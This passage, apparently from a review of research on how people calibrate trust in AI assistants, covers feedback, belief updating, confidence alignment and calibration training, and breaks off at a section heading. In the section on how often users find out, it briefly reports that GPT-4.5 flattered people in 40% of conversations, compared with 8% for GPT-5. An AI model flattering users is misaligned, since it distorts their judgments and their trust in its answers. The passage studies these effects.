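Even a long record of outcomes may not teach people to correct for an adviser's bias. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, had 60 people watch two advisers, both fictitious participants, search for an alien in pairs of pictures. Over 120 trials, people saw each adviser's answer and stated confidence, then the correct answer. In one comparison the advisers were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident, depending on the group.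 Participants then placed 60 bets, without feedback, based on conflicting advice from the two.

To bet well, participants had to adjust the underconfident adviser's stated confidence upward and the overconfident adviser's downward, but they did neither. They slightly favoured the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one, and they made no consistent correction for overconfidence. In another comparison, where the advisers were equally confident but one was right more often, participants favoured the more accurate one. They could learn which adviser was generally reliable without learning how to correct each adviser's stated confidence.

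Li and Steyvers's participants may have done better because they had to predict whether each answer was right and then saw their own mistakes. Stanciu and Fiser's participants mostly watched, and had to keep track of two advisers. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. But if active prediction matters, a user who reads an answer, accepts it and later happens to find out whether it was right may learn little from the experience.

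### What happens without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people need feedback to learn how reliable an assistant is. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice on five of them. In the first three, most participants discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could.

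The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
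|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person had confidently answered correctly | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person had confidently answered correctly | No | 38% | 48% |

The top two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The bottom two come from a third experiment, which randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. Students who got feedback followed the previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. When nobody told participants that the answers were wrong, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on how much they later relied on the assistant.

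The 67% is less reassuring than it looks because the assistant's final answer in the third experiment was always false. Participants began with an average confidence of 95% in the correct answer, but after seeing the assistant proved right four times, most of them switched to a wrong one. Users can't tell from an assistant's average accuracy which particular answer is wrong.

A hedge on the fifth answer might have helped, but Jones and colleagues did not vary hedging. In the terms of Li and Steyvers's model, they studied how people learn baseline trust but did not test whether people learn how much weight to give the assistant's expressions of doubt.

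People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had heard only false answers were no warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

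People sometimes relied on the assistant even when they had little trust in it. In the first experiment, people who had received feedback on four wrong answers rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about.

The results without feedback may be too pessimistic about ordinary use. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people learned how good human advisers were without being told the right answers. They could spot wildly implausible estimates, or notice whether an adviser agreed with things they already knew. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants had confidently answered half of the first four questions wrongly, so agreement was uninformative, as the researchers intended. People's confident knowledge is probably a better guide outside the laboratory. But users who judge an assistant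 by agreement will also think it reliable when it endorses their confident mistakes.

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any track record, people who had disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. By the fifth conversation, people followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right only half the time.

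Jones and colleagues conclude that users start with high trust in these assistants and lose it rather than gain it. But the evidence that errors reduce trust is stronger than the evidence that successes leave it unchanged. In an exploratory comparison that controlled for whether the assistant's claims were true, a good record raised reliance on GPT-5 from 74% to 90%, though another version of the analysis was inconclusive. Whether or not successes raise trust, new users seem to need evidence of an assistant's mistakes more than evidence of its successes to match their trust to its accuracy.

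### Why beliefs often stay put

Feedback can also fail to change what people say they believe. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten trials on each of three tasks with the same simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

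The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new estimate = (S × first estimate + number of right answers) / (S + number of answers seen)

S is the number of past answers that the first estimate counts as. If a user starts at 70% and S is 10, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 7/11, or about 64%. On average, participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula requires, which would leave this user at about 67%.

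That average is misleading because most estimates didn't move at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of estimates were exactly the same after feedback as before. The estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as the formula required. Selecting only the estimates that moved favours large changes, so this figure doesn't prove that people update almost perfectly once they pay attention.

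Estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. But people whose estimates never changed had seen outcomes that were, on average, just as surprising as those everyone else saw. By the end of a task, their estimates missed the assistant's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for people whose estimates had changed at least once. Some people may have repeated an estimate because they rounded away a small change of mind, or because they were bored with answering the same question 30 times. The results show that feedback often fails to change a stated belief, but they don't establish whether people privately learned anything.

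People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though accuracy on grammar is weak evidence of accuracy on pictures. People can still learn some distinctions between types of input. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* found that when a system was miscalibrated on one type, people lowered their trust for that type.

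### How often users find out

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why useful feedback is probably rare in everyday life, though they did not measure how rare. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, so errors are hard for them to spot. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes besides the assistant's help. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

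Other uses, such as running code, checking grammar and following citations, give quick and clear feedback, as Biswas and colleagues point out. The user who asks about medicines, tax rules, history and broken code would learn about the assistant's hedges mostly from the code, because a faulty program fails within seconds, while a mistake about tax may surface a year later and one about history may never surface. If beliefs carry over between subjects as they did between tasks, the user could come to trust answers about medicines because the code worked, though the assistant's hedges may be more or less accurate there.

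Suppose this user asks ten questions a day, gets a hedge on one answer in five, and finds out for one answer in twenty whether it was right. The user would need 100 days to see 50 outcomes, the number that Li and Steyvers's participants saw in nine minutes. In a year, the user would see about 182 outcomes, only about 36 of them for hedged answers. The user would also have to remember, perhaps weeks later, whether the assistant had sounded sure.

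By then the assistant may have changed. Jones and colleagues switched to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in 8%. Developers can also change how an assistant hedges, so what a user has learned about one model may not apply to its successor.

Users can get their own feedback by checking answers, but what they learn depends on which answers they check. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people shown first-person hedges checked hedged answers somewhat more often than unhedged ones. Someone who checked only hedged answers would learn how often the assistant's hedges were justified, but almost nothing about how often its unhedged answers were wrong.

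## How an assistant's confidence spreads to the user's own

How confident an assistant sounds may affect users even if they never find out whether its answers were right. Someone who reads confident answers about tax for a year could become surer of their own opinions on it, and someone who keeps reading hedges could become less sure. Psychologists use the term "confidence alignment" for the drift of one person's stated confidence towards a partner's. They studied it between people before looking for it between people and AI.

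### How confidence spreads between people

*The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and Tenney, 2021) reported six studies of how people's opinions of themselves change with the confidence of those around them. When the researchers randomly paired people to work together, partners came to overrate their own performance rankings by similar amounts. In a controlled experiment, people who observed overconfident peers became more overconfident themselves.

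According to a digest by the British Psychological Society, the effect was still present several days later, and two of the studies suggested that people were largely unaware of it. It could also pass along a chain of people. When participants guessed people's weights from photographs, their partner's fictitious former partner influenced how confident they were. In that study, the chain reduced underconfidence but did not make people overconfident.

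An experiment described in BBC Science Focus' *A seriously weird study just proved confidence is contagious* suggests that a confident partner can make people feel surer, rather than only state more confidence to fit in. Participants repeatedly made judgments alone, then with a simulated partner they believed to be a person, then alone again. Those with a more confident partner also became more confident in the judgments they made alone.

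*Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* used how much information people sought as a sign of their private confidence, since someone who is truly sure has less reason to look for more. In a setting without feedback, participants matched their partner's stated confidence and changed how much information they sought. In a setting with feedback and a rule for making joint decisions, they still matched their partner's stated confidence, but their search for information did not change. Because the settings differed in both feedback and the decision rule, feedback may not be the whole explanation. Everyday use of a chatbot is closer to the first setting, because users seldom get feedback and no rule combines their confidence with the assistant's.

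Aligning confidence helps two people who are about equally good at a task. If both use "80% sure" in the same way, they can go with whoever is surer. But if one is much better than the other, alignment hides the difference, and a user and an assistant are rarely equally good at the same question.

### An AI that was 80% sure and 80% right

In a 2025 experiment on predicting incomes, Li and colleagues tested whether people's confidence aligns with an AI's. The 270 participants each saw 120 profiles from census data, with eight facts such as age, occupation, education and weekly working hours. For each profile, they predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence on a slider from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with the AI and 40 alone again.

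The AI was a statistical model trained on other profiles from the same data, and it showed a percentage next to each prediction. It was right on 32 of its 40 profiles, or 80%, and its average confidence was 80.4%, so overall it was almost perfectly calibrated. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

In the middle block, people gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so any change in their self-confidence had to come from what the AI had displayed on earlier profiles. Li and colleagues also randomly assigned people to one of three groups, which gave the AI different roles. In the first, the AI advised people, who then made the final decision. In the second, it acted as a partner, and the computer chose whichever prediction had the higher confidence. The third group only watched the AI decide. Half of the participants in each group learned after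 every profile whether they had been right.

For each block, the researchers calculated the gap between a person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The table shows how much this gap shrank compared with the first block, in standard deviations.

| Participants | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after every profile | 0.32 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

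People's confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and most of the shift remained when they worked alone again. Feedback weakened the shift. Among people who got feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer reliably smaller in the last block than at the start. Li and colleagues' explanation is that people learned from the feedback how often they were right, which for most was well below 80%, and this pulled their confidence away from the AI's.

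The drift was small in absolute terms. Among people the AI advised, the gap in the middle block had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. If the spread was similar for everyone and in every block, the average gap shrank by about 2 points with the AI, and about 1.5 points of that reduction remained afterwards.

The AI's role made no detectable difference, so even people who only watched the AI seem to have moved toward its level of confidence. If that holds for chatbots, reading an assistant's answers could shift a user's confidence even if the user never acts on them.

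The people the AI advised also rated their confidence a second time, after seeing its prediction. The gap between these ratings and the AI's average was 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 for their first answers, and it was smallest when they ended up agreeing with the AI. People who accept an AI's answer appear to accept some of its confidence too. Chatbot users often have no first answer of their own, so their confidence may start out close to the assistant's.

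### Why a calibrated AI can make people worse calibrated

An AI's confidence describes how often the AI is right, so a user who copies it will be as confident as the AI's accuracy warrants, rather than their own.

Suppose a user is right 64% of the time and gives the same confidence on every question. If their confidence rises from 70% to 76%, it moves towards the AI's 80%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy doubles from 6 points to 12. The reliability part of the Brier score, which squares this gap, goes from 0.0036 to 0.0144, or four times as much error. If the user starts at 90% and falls to 84%, the gap narrows from 26 points to 20, and the squared error falls from 0.0676 to 0.0400. Both users moved six points towards the same well-calibrated AI, and only the second became better calibrated. (Six points is more than the average drift in the experiment, so the typical effect would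 be smaller.)

Li and colleagues sorted their participants in this way, by comparing each person's confidence with both their own accuracy and the AI's confidence.

| Person's confidence | Effect of moving towards the AI | People, middle block | People, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above their accuracy, below the AI's confidence | Worse calibration | 201 | 194 |
| Above both | Better calibration | 25 | 29 |
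| Below both | Better at first, worse if they overshoot | 44 | 47 |
| Below their accuracy, above the AI's confidence | Worse calibration | 0 | 0 |

About three quarters of participants were in the first row, meaning they were overconfident and the AI was even more confident. These proportions would be different with another AI. Li and colleagues suggest that an AI with lower confidence could help overconfident people, and a hedging assistant might do this. If its hedges lowered the first user's confidence from 70% to 66%, the user's calibration would improve even if they learned nothing about incomes. The same hedges would worsen the calibration of someone who was already underconfident.

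Poor calibration can also affect whether people take good advice. Among people the AI advised, those with larger calibration errors were more likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34) and less likely to abandon a right answer when it was wrong (−0.23). Their final decisions were also somewhat less accurate overall (−0.22). These correlations don't prove that poor calibration caused the differences, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites a study of 249 people with a similar result. Those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations that they should have accepted. An AI that makes users surer of themselves could therefore make them trust its advice less.

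Li and colleagues also checked whether the more accurate participants were more confident. In the first block, the correlation was weak, at 0.172. It fell to 0.058 with the AI and to 0.025 when people worked alone again, and neither figure could be distinguished from zero. Alignment could cause such a fall, because if everyone's confidence drifts towards 80%, an observer can learn less from it about who is good at the task.

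The fall in the correlation from 0.172 to 0.025 is weaker evidence than it first appears. Two separate samples of 270 people each, with the same true correlation, would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time. Li and colleagues measured the same people in each block, which changes the calculation, but they report no test of the difference.

The correlation also compares people with one another, so it doesn't show whether each person was more confident about the profiles they got right, which is what resolution measures. Li and colleagues' measure of alignment concerns a person's average confidence. A user could move towards an assistant's general level of doubt without learning which claims deserve doubt, much as the novices who watched a cautious AI judge white blood cells mainly became more cautious.

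### What a comparison group adds

Every participant in the income experiment saw the AI, so we can't tell how much their confidence would have changed over 120 predictions without it. Accuracy stayed level across the blocks, so participants probably didn't get better at the task, but familiarity can make people surer without making them more accurate. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so any general rise in their confidence would have looked like alignment with the AI's.

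Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence can't explain. But people with unusually high scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to the average on a second, even if nothing happens in between. The random assignment to feedback doesn't solve the problem either, because people learn from feedback how often they are right, and that could have held their confidence down with no AI present.

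The experiment used only one AI, so it can't show that a hesitant AI and a confident one shift people's confidence in different directions. Some accounts overlook this limit. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us*, from the lead author's university, describes highly confident people becoming less sure "when the AI displayed hesitation". Koch refers to people who had worked with a "high-confidence AI".

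An experiment on financial decisions shows how much self-confidence can change for other reasons. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and pensions, and never learned whether they were right. One group received AI advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it then withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions, which is a blunt way for an AI to signal its limits.

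In both groups, people's confidence in their own first answers fell from about 61 out of 100 on the first two decisions to between 52 and 53 on the last two. The last decisions came from a separate set and were harder, since the share of good first answers fell from about 75% to 62%. The two groups differed by less than one point at the end, so the comparison gives no sign that withholding advice, as was done in the selective group, makes people doubt themselves.

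Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, included people who got no AI advice. In their second study, 300 people wrote plans for four events: a staff retreat, an office open day, a camping trip and a dinner party. The researchers randomly assigned 146 of them to see a plan written by ChatGPT, but only for the second and third events. The other 154 worked alone throughout. Everyone rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after each plan.

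Seeing the AI's plans had no detectable effect on how confident people felt about planning the last event. Self-confidence fell slightly over the study, equally in both groups. The income experiment tested something different, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict this one.

| | Li and colleagues | Colombatto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Times people saw the AI's work | 40 | 2 |
| AI's stated confidence | A percentage every time | None |
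| Later task without AI | 40 more predictions of the same kind | A plan for a different event |
| When people rated their confidence | With each answer | Before starting the plan |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |
| Later self-confidence | Moved towards the AI's | No detectable effect of the AI |

Participants in the planning study read a standard notice that AI systems can make mistakes, but the plans came with no confidence rating, so people had no stated level of confidence to align with. Colombatto and colleagues add that two pieces of advice may be too few to change someone's general opinion of their own ability, and that a camping trip may be too unlike a dinner party for confidence to carry over. Their result suggests that brief exposure to fluent help doesn't make people surer of themselves on the next task, but it is weak evidence of what repeated displays of confidence would do.

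Neither experiment lasted longer than one session. A user who asks ten questions a day would read 40 answers in four days, and neither experiment shows whether the drift would keep growing, level off or fade after that. A stronger test would repeat the three blocks of income predictions with one group that never saw an AI and several groups whose AIs were equally accurate but differed in stated confidence. If people's confidence fell towards that of an AI stating 60% and rose towards that of an AI stating 90%, while confidence in the group without AI did not change, familiarity could not be the cause.

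### Feeling more capable while using an assistant

An assistant can also make people surer of themselves even when it expresses no confidence. Someone who finishes a good report with its help may take the report's quality as a sign of their own ability. Koch argues that people using AI judge themselves by the output, which improves faster than their understanding.

Colombatto and colleagues cite studies of web search that found a similar effect. People who had looked things up online rated their own knowledge more highly afterwards, as if they had already known what they found.

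In the best-known experiments on this with AI, Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people in one study and 452 in another logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions tests. By Koch's account, people using a language model in the first study scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern flattened or disappeared when people used it. People often overrate their performance without any help, so the size of the overestimate doesn't by itself show how much of it the AI caused.

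Students may misjudge what they have learned in the same way. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it and did not recognise the decline.

The planning study gives weaker support. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that AI advice raised people's self-confidence on the events where they received it. But after adjustment for initial confidence, people who saw the AI's plans were no more confident on average than those who worked alone. A one-unit difference in confidence before planning predicted a difference of 0.79 afterwards for people without advice and 0.68 for people with it. So advice raised the confidence of people who had felt unsure and slightly lowered that of people who had felt sure, compared with similar people who had no advice.

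The plans themselves fit Koch's argument better. People who saw the AI's plan covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. But the researchers had secretly deleted some important steps from the AI's plan, and people who saw it included only 17.9% of those steps, compared with 24.7% for people who had no AI plan.

Choosing to do without the AI can raise confidence too. In an earlier study by the same team, 200 people could ask for the AI's plan or decline it, and self-confidence rose more among those who declined. They may have taken pride in managing alone, or wanted to justify their choice. The rise was smaller when the researchers decided who would work alone, so the decision probably matters more than the absence of AI.

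Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Social Referent*, showed people jokes, stories, poems and pictures. Those who believed an AI had made the work became more confident in their own creative abilities than those who believed a person had. Reich and Teeny attribute this to social comparison, in which people judge themselves against whoever made the work.

PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports another experiment, in which people who thought their partner was a machine became less sure of their own judgments, although the researchers had told them it performed as well as a human. The researchers speculate that people assumed the machine was better anyway and deferred to it. These two results go in opposite directions, and both can occur without the AI saying how sure it is. A change in self-confidence after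 AI use is therefore not enough to show that alignment with the AI's confidence caused it.

Hedges might reduce this inflation by reminding people that the answer could be wrong. They might also add to it, if seeing which parts are uncertain makes people feel able to judge an answer without checking it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the others saw it as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. People who saw a score for each step opened the links in the answer for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no sign of uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the scores may have let people judge the answer's reliability for themselves. But both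 groups accepted wrong answers equally often (52%).

General warnings seem to affect trust in the AI more than trust in oneself. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health questions made people less willing to rely on the models. But people who saw the warnings were about as confident that they could decide when to rely on a model (3.85 out of 5) as people who saw none (3.97). The ratings don't measure how well anyone decided, so both groups' confidence may have been misplaced.

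### Whether users pick up the assistant's phrases

A year of reading "it's likely that" might also change how people write and speak. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people had to make joint decisions and talk about how sure they were. Most pairs settled on a shared set of expressions for confidence, and their expressed confidence became more alike.

None of the AI experiments described above tested this. They recorded confidence with sliders and rating scales, and did not count hedges in what people wrote. Li and colleagues list alignment in the language of uncertainty as a question for future research. These studies therefore do not support the claim that assistants are teaching people to hedge, or to stop hedging.

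A corpus study, which counts words and phrases in large collections of text, could look for such a change by comparing the same people's writing before and after they started using an assistant. It would have to exclude passages the assistant drafted, so that it measured only the users' own phrasing. It would also need a comparison group of similar writers who did not use an assistant, because language changes for many reasons. The study might find that users hedged more or that they hedged less. ChatGPT hedged in only 7.5% of its responses in the news-identification test of March 2025, so a user who copied that style would have picked up mostly plain assertions.

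Even a clear rise in users' hedging would not show that they had become better judges. To find out, researchers would have to check whether users' hedged claims were wrong more often than their unhedged ones.

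## Whether seeing an AI's probabilities teaches people calibration

A person can become as cautious as their assistant without learning to judge probabilities. Psychologists have tried to teach that skill directly for more than forty years, and their results show what the teaching usually requires and what people tend to learn.

### What calibration training has needed

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions. After every session, each person received a graph comparing their stated probabilities with how often they had been right, and discussed it with a trainer for 5 to 10 minutes, according to Stone and Opel (2000) in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions showed the same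 pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) reports a similar jump. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and those who received feedback on their calibration improved in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Telling people only how events turned out had very little effect. This sudden improvement suggests that people learn a simple correction, such as giving less extreme numbers, rather than gradually getting better at judging each case.

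Because a single outcome contains little information about calibration, trainers collect many judgments from each person and summarise them.

Even telling people how overconfident or underconfident they have been sometimes fails to improve their calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports experiments with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities had more inhabitants and said how sure they were. One group learned after each question whether they had been right. Another group also saw a score based on their stated confidence and, after each block of questions, a summary of their overconfidence or underconfidence. Calibration did not improve in either group.

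The evidence on outcome feedback is mixed, though. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite four studies in which it improved calibration and one in which it pushed overconfident people towards underconfidence. People in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots also learned quickly from outcomes, but they were learning how reliable an AI was rather than how sure to be of themselves.

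Even short training can improve calibration. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the app modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The exercises were not about football, so some of the learning seems to have carried over. The study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching to compare similar students.

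A much larger test came from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years, on questions such as who would win Taiwan's 2012 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive an hour of online training or none. The training encouraged people to consider how often similar events had happened, warned them about overconfidence, and had them answer test questions, state their confidence, and then see how accurate they had been.

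Among people who worked alone, overconfidence was 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 points with it. The benefit lasted through the forecasting year of about nine months. Trained people were 1.4 points less confident and 0.8 points more accurate, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence.

Experience improved calibration less than training did. The forecasters regularly received their Brier scores, and their calibration improved between the start and end of each tournament year. But forecasters with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. The forecasters were also unusually committed volunteers. More than a quarter had a PhD, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

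### Lower confidence or better judgment

Stone and Opel used slides of artworks to separate general caution from the ability to tell cases apart. They asked 84 students who knew little about art history to judge the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides, half easy and half hard, and later another 100.

In between, some students received personal feedback on their calibration, others heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. The table shows their scores before and after, with overconfidence in percentage points. A negative figure means underconfidence.

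| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Resolution, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| None | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback made people less confident but no better at telling the periods apart. On the easy slides it left them slightly underconfident, as if they had applied the same correction to every slide. The lecture raised accuracy on the hard slides from 57% to 71%, and resolution rose too. But people who heard it stayed just as overconfident on the hard slides and became more overconfident on the easy ones. Stone and Opel conclude that the two skills need separate training.

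Kelly and Mandel found a more striking case among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial calibration course lasting three to four hours. The course included six tests with feedback and taught analysts to assume their answer was wrong and explain why. A few days before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of questions about city populations. For some, they judged a statement true or false and said how sure they were. For others, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number.

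At first, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. After the course they were less confident about both, which improved their calibration on the ranges but made them more underconfident about the statements. Averaged across the two tasks, their bias fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1. The average was close to zero because their remaining overconfidence about the ranges nearly offset their underconfidence about the statements, so it does not show that they were well calibrated.

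The study had no comparison group, so other influences may have contributed. Still, analysts who had become better at sensing their own uncertainty should have grown more confident where they had been underconfident. Kelly and Mandel would have missed the problem if they had tested only the ranges. Researchers studying hedging assistants could miss the same problem if they tested only questions on which people start out overconfident.

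### One AI shown in three ways

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether an AI's probabilities could partly replace a trainer. In the experiment, 300 people recruited online looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that is a sign of cancer when there are too many. Participants knew that half of the cells were blasts.

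After studying 40 labelled examples, participants judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, and their chance of winning a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score. The analysis compared the first phase with 120 cells from the last phase.

The researchers showed everyone predictions from the same image-recognition model and told them its accuracy, which was about 94%. The three groups of 100 people differed only in how the model's certainty was shown. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because its developers had trained it to predict the probabilities that skilled people gave.

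For the second group, the researchers moved the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 until they matched the model's accuracy. On more than 80% of cells, this version gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". The table shows how each group did before and after seeing the AI's output.

| What people saw | Calibration error | Resolution | Accuracy |
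|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Recalibrated, more certain probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| Labels only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67.3% → 69.9% |

Calibration error, the reliability part of the Brier score, fell only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, and that group improved reliably more than either of the others. The average gap between people's stated probabilities and how often the cells were blasts fell from about 21 percentage points to 16 in this group, and did not fall in the other two. The cautious display described the model less accurately than the recalibrated version did, with a calibration error of 0.036 against 0.005.

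The size of the improvement is easier to see in the full Brier score. Half of the cells were blasts, so the uncertainty part is 0.25. The cautious group therefore began at about 0.063 − 0.058 + 0.25, or 0.255, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% for every cell. It ended at about 0.223. The group that saw the more certain probabilities classified 72% of the cells correctly but ended at about 0.257, also slightly worse than 0.25, because its members were so sure of their mistakes.

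Everyone had seen 100 correct answers in the first phase, but two of the groups were no better calibrated afterwards. This fits the older finding that outcomes alone often teach little, although the experiment had no group that didn't see the answers.

To describe what changed, the researchers fitted an equation that relates a person's stated probability to the actual probability that the cell is a blast:

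log-odds(actual probability) = α × log-odds(stated probability) + β

An α of 1 means the person is as certain as they should be, and a lower α means they are too certain. β measures any general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of a blast, and it was close to zero throughout. In the cautious group, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. It stayed at 0.28 in the recalibrated group and went from 0.29 to 0.33 in the group that saw only labels.

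With β at zero, a cell that an average member of the cautious group called 90% likely to be a blast had about a 65% chance of being one at the start and about a 77% chance by the end. People were still much too sure when they said 90%, but less so than before. These figures come from multiplying the log-odds of 90%, which is 2.20, by 0.29 for the start and 0.55 for the end, giving log-odds of 0.64 and 1.21.

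### Whether people learned which cells deserved doubt

Suppose a novice says that each of 20 cells is 90% likely to be a blast, and 13 of them are. The novice could fix the calibration error by saying "65%" about all 20, without learning anything about the cells. A second novice who had learned which cells were doubtful might say "90%" about ten of them, nine of which are blasts, and "40%" about the other ten, four of which are. Both novices would be perfectly calibrated, but only the second could use these probabilities to decide which cells needed another look.

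To find out which kind of change had happened, the researchers replaced each stated probability with the actual probability the equation gave for it, which removes any general shift in certainty. The first novice's old "90%" and new "65%" both become 65%, so nothing seems to have changed. The second novice's answers stay divided between 90% and 40%.

The researchers then checked whether people's corrected probabilities had become more spread out around the same average. A wider spread would make people's judgments more useful for any decision that depended on them. Statisticians call these judgments more Blackwell-informative, after David Blackwell, who developed the comparison in 1951.

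The spread increased very slightly and by about the same amount in all three groups. Labels don't show how doubtful a cell is, so people who saw only labels could not have learned this from the AI. The small increase probably reflects the general rise in accuracy, which was about 3 percentage points in every group. People who saw the cautious probabilities adopted much of the AI's general level of certainty, but there was no sign in the analysis that they had learned where to be uncertain.

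This evidence is weaker than the result on calibration. The researchers did not preregister the comparison of spread, and they judged it from graphs without a statistical test. Resolution rose by 0.008 more in the cautious group than in the recalibrated group, with plausible values for that difference running from −0.001 to 0.017, so people may have learned a little about which cells were difficult. They also saw only 100 examples of the AI's probabilities, which gave them little chance to learn what made a cell doubtful.

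The general shift helps explain why the more certain display failed. Before they saw the AI, people gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90% for almost half of the cells. An even more certain AI gave them no example of doubt. The cautious AI's less extreme probabilities suited people who were right only about 70% of the time. As in the income experiment by Li and colleagues, the benefit depends on how confident people are at the start. The same display would probably make underconfident people more underconfident, as the course did for the analysts on true-or-false statements.

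### How far the result reaches

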